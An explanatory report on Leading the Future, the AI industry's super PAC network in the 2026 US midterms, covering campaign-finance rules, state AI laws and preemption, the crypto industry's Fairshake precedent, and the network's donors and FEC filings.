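# Leading the Future: the AI industry's super PAC in the 2026 US midterm elections

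## Super PACs, disclosure rules and state AI laws

Leading the Future is a network of political spending groups that leading figures in the American AI industry launched in August 2025 to influence the 2026 midterm elections. Those elections filled all 435 House seats and about a third of the Senate. Most of the network's money came from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. In January 2026 the network said it had raised $125 million. It wanted a Congress that would set one federal standard for AI and stop the states from writing their own AI laws.

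The Leading the Future network consists of four groups. The parent, also called Leading the Future, is a super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it stays independent of the candidates. Two other super PACs handle spending on individual races, Think Big for Democratic candidates and American Mission for Republican ones. The fourth group, Build American AI, is a nonprofit that, unlike the super PACs, does not have to disclose its donors.

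### What a super PAC may and may not do

In the 2025–26 election cycle, an individual could give a House or Senate candidate's campaign at most $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election, and a corporation could give nothing from its treasury. A super PAC, by contrast, may accept unlimited amounts from individuals, corporations, unions and other political committees, according to *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that collects and publishes reports of money in federal elections. Foreign nationals, federal contractors, national banks and federally chartered corporations may not contribute, but a contractor's executives may give as private citizens.

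A super PAC can raise unlimited money but may not give any of it to federal candidates or parties, as the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* explains. It can instead make independent expenditures. An archived FEC page, *Super PACs and Other Independent Expenditure Filers*, defines these as spending "expressly advocating the election or defeat of clearly identified federal candidates", without cooperation with a candidate, a campaign or a party and not at their request or suggestion. So a super PAC can run a month of television ads praising a candidate, but it cannot ask the campaign manager what the ads should say. It can read the campaign's website, though, and many campaigns post messages there that they would like outside groups to use. The FEC also lets candidates ask a donor for up to $5,000 on a super PAC's behalf.

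Super PACs date from 2010, when two court rulings made them possible. On January 21 the Supreme Court held in *Citizens United v. FEC* that corporations may spend unlimited sums from their own treasuries on independent expenditures. Two months later a federal appeals court in Washington held in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* that the government may not cap contributions to a committee that makes only independent expenditures. The court reasoned that if such spending does not corrupt candidates, neither do the gifts that fund it. Before *SpeechNow*, such a committee could take only $5,000 a year from an individual, an FEC spokeswoman told PBS in 2010. That summer the FEC issued two advisory opinions that applied both rulings and let these committees take unlimited corporate and union money as well. The FEC's *Summary of PAC Activity* counted 2,052 super PACs at the end of 2025, with $1.1 billion in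 receipts for that year.

Critics have long disputed the legal premise that independent spending does not corrupt. In *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), the Campaign Legal Center, an advocacy group that wants *Citizens United* overturned, applies this criticism to AI money. It argues that a super PAC's presence or absence can decide who is able to mount a serious campaign and whether the winner later supports a bill that the donors dislike. This requires no coordination, because a politician only has to know that the money exists. Such influence is hard to prove because a member of Congress who already agreed with the donors will vote the same way as one whom the money swayed, and the spending records will look identical.

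### Nonprofits and dark money

Build American AI is regulated mainly under the tax code rather than election law. Ballotpedia's *Campaign finance* lists groups of its type as social welfare groups under Section 501(c)(4). Such a group must exist mainly to benefit the public in some way. It can take part in elections as long as they are not its main activity. It can also accept gifts of any size, lobby without limit for its cause, and keep its donors' names private. Critics call political spending by groups that do not disclose the source of their money "dark money".

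The secrecy covers donors more than spending. A group that is not a political committee must still report to the FEC when it spends $10,000 or more on independent expenditures in an election, using a separate form described in the FEC's *48-hour reports for independent expenditure filers*. But the rule applies to ads that call for a vote for or against someone. An ad that promotes AI's benefits, or urges viewers to phone their senator about a bill, usually falls outside it. A 501(c)(4) group may also give to a super PAC, which reports the nonprofit as its donor, so the public record does not identify the nonprofit's own donors.

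### How to read an FEC report

Four figures in a super PAC's regular reports to the FEC matter here. *Receipts* are all the money that came in during the reporting period, and the report names every donor who gave more than $200 in a year. *Disbursements* are all the money that went out, whether for ads, salaries, consultants or gifts to other committees. *Independent expenditures* are the disbursements spent on openly supporting or opposing candidates. *Cash on hand* is the money left on the last day of the period. Pledges don't count as receipts, so if a donor commits $20 million and pays half, the report shows $10 million, even if a press release announced the full amount.

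Transfers cause most of the confusion. Affiliated committees may transfer unlimited amounts to each other, according to the FEC's *Affiliation of nonconnected PACs*, and each committee files its own report. In a hypothetical example, a donor gives $10 million to a parent super PAC. The parent spends $1 million on staff, sends $4 million to an affiliate that backs Democrats and $3 million to one that backs Republicans, and keeps $2 million. The Democratic affiliate then spends $3 million on ads, and the Republican one spends $2.5 million.

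| Millions of dollars | Receipts | Disbursements | Independent expenditures | Cash on hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Democratic affiliate | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Republican affiliate | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Simple sum | 17 | 13.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Network as a whole | 10 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 |

The receipts add up to $17 million, although only $10 million entered the network. The $7 million in transfers is counted twice, once when the parent receives the donor's check and again when the affiliates receive their shares. Total disbursements are overstated by the same $7 million. Independent expenditures and cash on hand add up correctly, because each dollar is spent on ads only once and is held in only one account at a time. If the same donor has promised another $5 million for the spring, the network can announce that it has raised $15 million, which doesn't match any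 figure in the table.

The FEC's own super PAC totals have the same flaw. The agency subtracts transfers between national and state committees before it publishes totals for the political parties, but its *Formula calculations for statistical tables* lists no such subtraction for super PACs. The agency adds up each super PAC's receipts, so the $1.1 billion total for 2025 counts some money more than once.

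In a year without federal elections, most committees report only twice. The FEC's *2025 Semi-annual reports (PACs and parties)* set July 31, 2025 as the deadline for the first half of that year and January 31, 2026 for the second. A super PAC that registered in August 2025 and kept to this schedule could collect money for more than five months before it had to name any donors. In 2026, super PACs had to choose between monthly and quarterly reports, as the FEC's *Supplemental filing information for PACs and parties (2026)* explains, and all of them owed another report after the election.

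According to the FEC's *2026 Quarterly reports*, the last reports due before the November 3 election covered money received through October 14. Money received from October 15 onward went into a report due on December 3, a month after the vote.

Spending is disclosed much faster than donations. Once a committee's independent expenditures in a race reach $10,000, it has 48 hours to report them. In the last 20 days before an election, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours, according to the FEC's *Independent expenditures*. These reports list the amount, the candidate and whether the ad was for or against, but not the donors whose money paid for it. In a primary, voters could therefore learn within two days that a group called Think Big had bought ads against a candidate, but wait weeks or months to find out who its latest donors were.

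### Why primaries in safe seats attract outside money

Most House seats are safe, meaning that one party is almost certain to win the general election. In the minority that are competitive, independent raters give either party a real chance. In a safe seat, the dominant party's primary effectively decides who goes to Congress, and it takes place months before November with far fewer voters.

Suppose 350,000 people in a hypothetical district vote in November and 60,000 vote in the dominant party's primary. With five candidates and no runoff, 18,000 votes might be enough to win the nomination and, in effect, the seat. A group that spends $1 million on the primary spends about $17 per voter, compared with less than $3 in November. Primary voters are also easier to persuade, because they can't use party labels to choose between the candidates and many know little about any of them. The candidates'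 own budgets are often small, since they have to raise money in contributions of $3,500 or less. In a competitive general election, both parties and their allies may spend tens of millions of dollars, so another $1 million is hard to notice.

Super PACs pay more than candidates for some advertising, because broadcasters must offer candidates their lowest rate in the 45 days before a primary but don't have to offer it to super PACs. The extra cost is only a nuisance to a donor with a nine-figure budget. Judging a super PAC's influence afterward is a bigger problem. If it backs front-runners in safe seats, most of its candidates will win whether or not its ads changed any votes, so its win rate is weak evidence of influence. Races where it backed an underdog or tried to defeat someone who was ahead are better evidence.

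### The state laws and what preemption would do to them

States passed their own AI laws while Congress debated. California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It has been in force since January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, sponsored by state assemblyman Alex Bores, takes effect on January 1, 2027 and imposes similar duties. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, the first broad state law on AI, never took effect. The state repealed it in May 2026 and replaced it with a narrower law, also due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

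Both New York and Colorado had retreated from stricter versions of their AI laws. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, after amendments that brought it closer to California's law. New York adopted California's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue for the developers with the heaviest duties and cut the maximum fines to a tenth of what they had been, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But New York also gave a new state office the power to write further rules, and the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls some of the act's provisions "a marked departure" from California's. Registration for developers opened in November 2026, and on November 17 the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney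 General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported.

Colorado's law covers a different subject, software that makes or shapes important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job or a loan. The 2024 act required companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Its replacement drops that requirement, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes, and relies mainly on transparency and consumer rights. Even this narrower law may not start on time. Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued over the original act in April 2026, and in October Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was on hold while the state's attorney general worked on the detailed rules.

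Preemption occurs when a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. The Constitution ranks valid federal law above state law, but the effect on state laws depends on how Congress writes the statute. Some federal laws set a minimum, or floor. For example, no state may allow employers to pay less than the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour to the workers it covers, but many states require much more. Other federal laws set a maximum, or ceiling, that states cannot exceed. Congress did roughly this with commercial email in the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, which displaced most state spam laws, including a stricter California law that was about to take effect.

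The argument over AI is mostly about whether federal law should set a floor or a ceiling. A company that wants the same rules everywhere needs a ceiling, because states could add their own requirements to a floor. Supporters of state laws fear that a low ceiling would replace SB 53 and the RAISE Act with something weaker, or with nothing if Congress simply barred states from acting. The phrase "one federal standard" could describe either a strict national law or one with no real requirements.

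President Donald Trump tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. His executive order of December 11, 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order could not itself cancel those laws. The administration would have to win in court, state by state, or find an existing statute that gave an agency the power to override them. A new act of Congress would be quicker and much harder to undo, and Leading the Future's donors were funding the super PAC to get one.

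## How Leading the Future was founded on the crypto industry's example, 2024–2025

Some of Leading the Future's donors had paid for a similar campaign in the 2024 elections. Cryptocurrency companies and their investors funded a super PAC called Fairshake, and Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in both crypto and AI, was among its largest donors. The crypto industry's main opponent in Washington was the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which treated many crypto tokens as securities and sued companies that traded them. The industry wanted Congress to pass friendlier rules.

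### Fairshake's method in 2024

Fairshake first built a very large fund, and politicians soon knew about it. At the end of January 2024, nine months before the election, news emerged that Fairshake and its affiliates had more than $85 million to spend (Fortune, 2024). By June 30, crypto companies had put over $119 million into the elections, nearly all of it through super PACs, according to Public Citizen's *Big Crypto, Big Spending*. Most of it came from the exchange Coinbase and the payments company Ripple. Axios' *Silicon Valley's political muscles* (2024), which summarizes a New Yorker investigation by Charles Duhigg, puts the industry's share of all corporate donations to PACs in that cycle at almost half.

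Fairshake then spent heavily against a few opponents. In February 2024 it put $10 million into ads attacking the integrity of Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman who was running for an open Senate seat in California and had voted against bills that the industry supported. Porter lost the primary. According to Bloomberg's *Crypto's Political Money Cannon Still Has Millions to Deploy* (2024), the industry took this as proof that hurting its enemies was worth as much as helping its friends. From August it went after Sherrod Brown of Ohio, the Democratic chair of the Senate Banking Committee and a prominent critic of crypto. Fairshake's Republican affiliate spent $40.13 million to help Brown's challenger, Bernie Moreno, a car dealer who had also founded a blockchain company. That final figure comes from Semafor's *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?*

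Fairshake also supported friendly candidates in both parties. It spent on Republicans through its affiliate Defend American Jobs and on Democrats through another affiliate, Protect Progress. The table lists the larger sums that Bloomberg reported in October 2024, with Semafor's final figure for Ohio.

| Race in 2024 | Spending by Fairshake and its affiliates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio Senate | $40.1 million for Bernie Moreno (R) | Won |
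| California Senate primary | $10 million against Katie Porter (D) | Porter lost |
| Michigan Senate | Over $10 million for Elissa Slotkin (D) | Won |
| Arizona Senate | $10 million for Ruben Gallego (D) | Won |
| Utah Senate primary | $3.4 million for John Curtis (R) | Won |
| Alabama House seat | Almost $2.5 million for Shomari Figures (D) | Won |
| New York House primary | $2 million against Jamaal Bowman (D) | Bowman lost |
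| Missouri House primary | $1.4 million against Cori Bush (D) | Bush lost |

Estimates of the total vary a little. Moore (2024), a reporter for the investigative site Sludge, counted $120 million by late September, more than any other outside group except the main super PACs behind Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. Bloomberg reported $140 million a month later, while *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics*, in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, gives about $135 million for the whole year. The Ohio race took nearly 30 percent of either of the last two totals.

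The ads almost never mentioned crypto. In Ohio they praised Moreno's family and his Trump-aligned views on energy. In another race, according to Transformer, they called a candidate a "liar" and a "bully" and falsely suggested that the candidate had taken money from drug and oil companies. Most voters had no strong opinion about crypto, so ads about it would probably have swayed few of them, but the politicians knew who was paying. A former Coinbase employee told Duhigg that the effort was about "hitting politicians where they are most sensitive—reelection".

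Fairshake didn't always need to buy ads to influence candidates. It stayed out of Nevada's Senate race, yet both candidates added pro-crypto language to their websites. Bloomberg could not tell whether they wanted the industry's money or feared becoming a target, but a person familiar with the PAC said its backers considered either motive a success. Rick Claypool of the consumer group Public Citizen described the message to lawmakers as "Support us and we'll stay out of your race."

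### Did the crypto money work?

Fairshake won almost all the races it spent on, as Transformer notes. But many of its candidates were likely to win anyway, and it did less well in some close races. In October 2024 it backed Michelle Steel, a California Republican, and Yadira Caraveo, a Colorado Democrat, in close House races, and both lost.

The defeats Fairshake took credit for had other possible causes too. The pro-Israel lobby AIPAC spent several times as much as Fairshake against Bowman and Bush. In California, Adam Schiff, the eventual winner, ran ads that raised the profile of Republican Steve Garvey, who then beat Porter for the second spot on the November ballot.

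Ohio offers better evidence that Fairshake's money mattered. AIPAC did not spend against Brown, and Bloomberg reported in October that Moreno had erased a six-point deficit since the crypto money started to arrive. Josh Vlasto, then speaking for Defend American Jobs, said that Brown had been "on a path to victory" before the group stepped in. Moreno won by less than four points, and $40 million in spending could plausibly have made that difference. But Trump carried Ohio by 11 points on the same day, so Brown, a Democratic incumbent, might have lost without any crypto spending. Republicans won 53 Senate seats, so Brown would have lost the Banking Committee chair even if he had won.

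In July 2025, Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which set federal rules for stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Eighteen Democratic senators voted for it, including Slotkin and Gallego, each of whom had benefited from about $10 million in Fairshake spending. The industry had hoped for this sequence, but it doesn't prove that the spending caused the votes. Slotkin had introduced and supported pro-crypto legislation in the House before Fairshake helped her Senate campaign. Trump had also courted crypto donors and wanted the bill. In May 2024, 71 House Democrats had already voted for a bill to limit the SEC's authority over crypto, which Bowman and Bush opposed. Porter had lost by then, though, and her defeat may have influenced some of the 71.

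Crypto's example appealed to other industries even without proof that it worked. Claypool predicted that they would try to copy it, and in September 2026 the Campaign Legal Center said the AI donors were closely following crypto's model.

### The launch in August 2025

Leading the Future grew out of talks in 2025 between Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz and Chris Lehane of OpenAI. Both had worked on crypto politics. McCune, who runs the venture firm's political strategy, had helped draft digital asset legislation as deputy staff director of the House Financial Services Committee, according to his profile on the firm's website. Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had been behind much of Coinbase's political work during the Fairshake campaign. Before that, he led Airbnb's policy team, and a former colleague there told the New Yorker that "the goal was intimidation".

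The Wall Street Journal, quoted by Transformer, reported that Lehane took part in "initial conversations" about the need for industry-friendly AI policies. This is evidence that he was involved in the idea, but it doesn't show that he controlled the super PAC. The public list of supporters included Greg and Anna Brockman as individuals, but not OpenAI.

The two companies had supported a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which passed the House but had recently died in the Senate after opposition from both parties (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*). Leading the Future registered with the FEC in mid-August. It launched publicly on August 25, more than 14 months before the election (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *Andreessen Horowitz Backs $100 Million Pro-AI Political Push*).

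The network said in its launch statement, reprinted in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), that it had more than $100 million in initial funding "already committed". Much of this was still only promised, and the parent super PAC's FEC report shows receipts of $50.3 million by the end of December. But a $100 million announcement could warn politicians long before the money arrived, as Fairshake's $85 million had warned them in early 2024.

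Besides Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans, the statement listed the AI search company Perplexity, the investor Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the data analysis company Palantir, and the investor Ron Conway. Conway's inclusion was surprising because he was a major Democratic donor who had given Fairshake $500,000 but broken with it in 2024 over its support for Moreno. "How short sighted and stupid can you possibly be," he wrote to Andreessen and other industry leaders in an email that Bloomberg saw. Moore (2025), in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook*, concluded that Conway had reconciled with Andreessen and Horowitz for the sake of AI. In October 2025, Conway gave Leading the Future $500,000 as well.

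The network said it would fight policies that "stifle innovation", let China take the lead in AI or keep the technology's benefits from spreading. It also planned to oppose "those who support that agenda" in both primaries and general elections. It would start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio, then expand nationwide in 2026.

These aims were broad enough to cover almost any dispute over AI regulation. The launch statement did not say which safety rules the network would accept, and it did not ask Congress to override state laws. The network's two leaders, Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, were more specific, telling the Wall Street Journal that a "vast force" wanted to slow AI down and create "a patchwork of regulation", and that Leading the Future would counter it. McCune gave the firm's reasons in a post on X, arguing that bad policy would put America's economic strength and national security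 at risk.

### Who runs the network and how it is divided

Vlasto and Moffatt come from opposite parties. Vlasto, a partner at the consulting firm Bamberger & Vlasto, had been press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to New York governor Andrew Cuomo, both Democrats. He had been a Fairshake spokesman since 2023 and still was when Leading the Future began. Moffatt was digital director of Mitt Romney's presidential campaign and runs Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm founded in 2009. Its clients have included the Republican National Committee. According to the launch statement, they have also included more than half of the party's current congressional leadership, and the firm has raised over $2 billion online. Targeted Victory has corporate clients too, and Transformer criticizes Moffatt for earlier work on misleading ad campaigns for Meta against its rival TikTok.

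The network's structure follows Fairshake's closely. Leading the Future collects most of the money and passes some of it to Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones, as Fairshake did for crypto with Protect Progress and Defend American Jobs. Separate committees are useful because federal law requires an ad to identify the group that paid for it, and a Democratic primary voter may distrust a group that is also electing Republicans. Late in the campaign the network added another super PAC, Building the Future, to support candidates who favor data centers. It started running ads in mid-October 2026, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, an online tracker of the network's money.

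Citation Needed argues that moving money through several committees obscures where it came from. For the super PACs, this is mostly an inconvenience, since anyone can look up the parent committee's donors in its FEC reports. The objection is stronger for Build American AI, which can keep its donors secret.

Coinbase, a Fairshake ally, also founded a nonprofit, Stand With Crypto, which graded politicians on their support for the industry. Leading the Future promised similar scorecards for AI in its launch statement. It also said its nonprofits would develop policy, organize supporters and respond quickly to what it called misinformation.

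### The White House's irritation

Leading the Future and the Trump administration both favored light regulation of AI and opposed separate rules in each state, and Andreessen and Brockman were major financial backers of Trump. But NBC News reported in October 2025 that the White House was unhappy with the industry's donations to the network. Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* links the displeasure to the network's support for Democrats and to Vlasto's years working for Schumer and Cuomo. Fairshake had earlier drawn a similar objection from Conway, for helping a Republican take a Democratic Senate seat. A bipartisan super PAC is likely to draw complaints from both parties, because any seat it helps one party win may cost the other its majority.

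The White House was displeased with Leading the Future, and Trump's allies tried to set up an alternative, but no visible rival emerged during the primaries. At the end of March 2026, Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, launched a nonprofit called Innovation Council Action that claimed to have $100 million to promote the president's AI agenda. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, publicly welcomed it. Almost three months later, Transformer could find no record of any election spending by the group, and its video praising American AI companies had 15 views on YouTube. A spokesperson replied that earlier reports about its spending and structure were still accurate. As a nonprofit, it could have spent money on other advocacy without disclosing it yet.

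### Build American AI's first campaign

Build American AI became public on October 29, 2025. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the group would run ads about AI policy, while the super PACs focused on candidates. A person familiar with its plans said it would spend at least $10 million by the spring. Moffatt and Vlasto told Axios that it would highlight what AI could do for workers and challenge "misinformation being spread by ideological groups".

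The first campaign began on November 24 with a budget of $10 million. It aimed to persuade Congress to write a national AI policy that would override state laws, according to Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing 'uniform' national policy* (2025), a repost of a CNBC story. Nathan Leamer, the group's executive director, said there was "broad public demand" for such a policy. Unlike Fairshake, which had kept crypto out of its ads, Build American AI was trying to win a public argument about AI. Crypto had been a minor issue for most voters in 2024. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto's Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) noted that AI was already a common worry by the time the network was ready to spend on candidates, with voters increasingly concerned about energy costs and jobs.

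### The first two races

On November 17, 2025, a week before the policy campaign began, the network named Alex Bores as its first opponent. Bores, the New York assemblyman behind the RAISE Act, was running in the Democratic primary for the 12th Congressional District in Manhattan. Moffatt and Vlasto accused him of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country's lead in AI, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot* (2025). Bores (2026) later wrote in The Nation that he had learned the news by phone a day earlier, while he and his wife were getting ready to celebrate their wedding anniversary. The network first promised to spend "millions" against him and three weeks later raised this to at least $10 million.

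Bores was an odd target if the goal was only to keep a likely winner out of Congress. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, pointed out that he was one of many candidates for Jerrold Nadler's seat and nowhere near the front. Fairshake, by contrast, had targeted a sitting committee chair and a well-known congresswoman. Bores mattered because he had sponsored a state bill, the RAISE Act, which the legislature had passed but Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet signed. The announcement therefore also showed other state lawmakers that sponsoring such a bill might make them targets.

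The first candidate the network backed was Chris Gober, a conservative lawyer running in the Republican primary for an open House seat in Texas. CNN's Gold reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that the opening ads covered the Texas and New York races together, so the network began with one candidate from each party, both competing for safe seats.

American Mission spent about $372,000 to air a pro-Gober ad before the March 2026 primary, according to the tracking firm AdImpact, cited in The Texas Tribune (2026). Gober won the nomination. The ad called Gober a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior". It did not explicitly mention AI, and came closest in a line about Gober's support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China".

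## Where the $125 million came from and what the January 2026 filings show

By the end of 2025, the network had entered two House races and spent about $362,000 on independent expenditures. In late January 2026, it announced that it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and started the new year with $70 million in cash, according to the news site NOTUS (2026). The reports its super PACs filed with the FEC that week show only $51 million in receipts and $49.6 million in remaining cash.

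Both sets of figures could be true. The announcement covered the nonprofit Build American AI as well as the super PACs, and it reportedly included commitments, which FEC reports leave out.

### What the three super PACs reported

The filings date from Friday, January 30, a day before the deadline. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) is timestamped 3 p.m. that day, and Bloomberg Government published *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) a little over two hours later.

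The table gives each super PAC's totals for 2025, which the FEC (2026) compiled in March. The column for outside donors leaves out transfers within the network and $210,579 in bank interest.

| 2025 | Receipts | From outside donors | Disbursements | Independent expenditures | Cash on December 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $50,310,579 | $50,100,000 | $11,039,408 | $0 | $39,271,172 |
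| Think Big | $5,500,000 | $500,000 | $118,353 | $118,350 | $5,381,648 |
| American Mission | $5,250,000 | $250,000 | $261,848 | $243,525 | $4,988,152 |
| Simple sum | $61,060,579 | $50,850,000 | $11,419,609 | $361,875 | $49,640,972 |
| Without internal transfers | $51,060,579 | $50,850,000 | $1,419,609 | $361,875 | $49,640,972 |

The last row removes the $10 million that Leading the Future sent to its two affiliates on December 15, half to each.

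Most of the conflicting press figures come from different cells of this table. The $50.3 million figure is the parent's receipts, including the interest. Bloomberg Government's "$50.8 million haul" matches what outside donors gave to all three committees. The $39.3 million cash figure is the parent's balance, and the $49.6 million figure is the combined balance of all three. NOTUS at one point gives American Mission $5.25 million in cash, but that was the amount it had received, and it held just under $5 million.

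The super PACs had hardly begun to spend. The largest cost apart from the ads was the parent's overhead, $539,408. About $386,000 of that went to Prusik Partners, a company with a Nevada address, mostly for management consulting and legal fees. Another $89,000 paid for polling.

### The other $74 million

About $74 million of the announced $125 million had therefore not reached the super PACs by the end of the year. Some of it probably went to Build American AI, though little of that came through Leading the Future. NOTUS reported that Leading the Future gave the nonprofit $5 million, the same amount it gave each affiliated super PAC, but its filing lists only one donation to the nonprofit, $500,000 on October 9, 2025. That donation, the $10 million in transfers and the overhead account for all $11.04 million of its disbursements.

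If Build American AI spent close to the $10 million budget of its November campaign, nearly all the money came from donors whom the FEC reports don't name. They may be the same donors who funded the super PACs. The nonprofit's annual return to the Internal Revenue Service must at least state how much it raised in total.

If the network had $70 million at the end of December, about $20.4 million of it was outside the three super PACs, most likely in the nonprofit Build American AI. The public record can't confirm this, because the $70 million is the network's own figure.

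The same figure helps estimate how much of the $125 million had been promised but not yet received. The network's receipts must equal the cash it had left plus what it had spent. The network said it had $70 million left. Its super PACs had spent about $0.9 million outside the network, and Build American AI had spent between nothing and its full $10 million budget. So the network had received between $71 million and $81 million, and between $44 million and $54 million was still to come.

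Two large sums would fit that range. Andreessen Horowitz paid another $25 million in February 2026. The Brockmans had promised $50 million in total, according to the super PAC's account cited in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026), and had paid half, leaving $25 million unpaid. The two sums add up to $50 million. If the firm and the couple had each promised $50 million, that would also explain the launch figure of more than $100 million. This is a reconstruction, though, and the firm may have decided on its February gift later.

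In April 2026, the network said that it and its affiliated groups had raised "more than $140 million" to date, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. Leading the Future alone had received $25 million since January. If all of that had been new money on top of the $125 million announced in January, the total should have reached $150 million. The smaller increase suggests that the January figure already included at least some of the money received in February.

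Others soon repeated the $125 million as money already received. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026), which announced a complaint about payments through shell companies, said the network had "raised over $125 million" from a handful of investors. The difference between pledged and paid money became important in the fall, when one donor decided not to pay the rest of a pledge.

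### The donors and their stated reasons

Only seven donors appear in the disclosed receipts of the three super PACs through mid-October 2026, counting Andreessen and Horowitz as two donors and not counting their firm as a third.

| Donor | Committee | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, half each | Leading the Future | August 22, 2025 | $25,000,000 |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, half each | Leading the Future | February 11, 2026 | $25,000,000 |
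| Greg Brockman | Leading the Future | September 12, 2025 | $12,500,000 |
| Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | September 12, 2025 | $12,500,000 |
| Ron Conway | Think Big | October 21, 2025 | $500,000 |
| Joe Lonsdale, through Lonsdale Enterprises | American Mission | By December 31, 2025 | $250,000 |
| Perplexity | Leading the Future | August 22, 2025 | $100,000 |
| Total | | | $75,850,000 |

Four people gave almost 99 percent of this money. Andreessen and Horowitz gave about two-thirds of the total, and the Brockmans gave about one-third. The launch statement also named the other three donors, who gave $850,000 between them. The Brockmans had given 100 times as much as Palantir co-founder Lonsdale, a difference that Campaign Legal Center's description of the donors as "including the leaders of OpenAI and Palantir" leaves out.

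The gift from Andreessen Horowitz is easy to count twice. Leading the Future's report first lists $25 million from A16Z Capital Management, the firm's management company. The next page lists $12.5 million from Horowitz and $12.5 million from Andreessen, both with the same date. These two entries are labeled "partnership attribution" and cover the same $25 million, because the FEC requires a committee that receives money from a partnership to show which partners it came from. The report's $50.1 million total includes this money only once, along with $25 million from the Brockmans and $100,000 from Perplexity. NOTUS wrote that Andreessen and Horowitz each "personally gave $12.5 million", which is correct if those amounts are not added to the firm's $25 million.

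Andreessen Horowitz and Perplexity gave $25.1 million on August 22, three days before the launch statement announced more than $100 million. The parent therefore had about a quarter of the advertised sum in its account at launch. The day after the launch, Fortune (2025) reported that the super PAC "is putting $100 million toward supporting AI-friendly politicians".

The donors' public reasons were mostly general. Andreessen Horowitz's, given in McCune's post, were about the economy and national security, while Lonsdale's and Perplexity's, given in the launch statement, were about innovation and China. When the January figures came out, the network's leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, said lawmakers "can't afford to be distracted by demagoguery". None of these statements mentions a financial interest, although Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies and Perplexity is one. A donor can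 sincerely believe that light regulation is good for the country and also expect to profit from it, so the statements don't show how much each motive mattered.

Of the two smaller individual donors, Lonsdale gave to the Republican affiliate and Conway to the Democratic one, Think Big. Conway's choice fits his earlier break with Fairshake, but it gave him little control over the network. By October 14, 2026, Think Big had also received $24.5 million from Leading the Future, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), so Conway had supplied 2 percent of its funds. Its largest expense was $8.16 million in ads against Alex Bores, a Democrat.

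### Greg Brockman, OpenAI and MAGA Inc.

OpenAI does not appear as a donor in any of these reports, and the Brockmans gave their own money. FEC forms include each donor's employer and occupation, so the parent's report identifies Greg Brockman as president and co-founder of OpenAI. Trackers that group gifts by employer can make it look as if the company had paid. Citation Needed, for example, lists an AI company as giving the network $25 million, the amount the Brockmans gave.

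OpenAI was legally separate from Leading the Future, but the two had close political ties. OpenAI's Chris Lehane had helped start the network, and the company's executives, like the network, argued against a patchwork of state laws. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes Leading the Future as "bankrolled by the president of OpenAI and its investors", which correctly attributes the money to them rather than to the company. These ties don't prove that OpenAI directed the gifts, but they explain why critics and many of the company's employees held OpenAI responsible for what the super PAC did.

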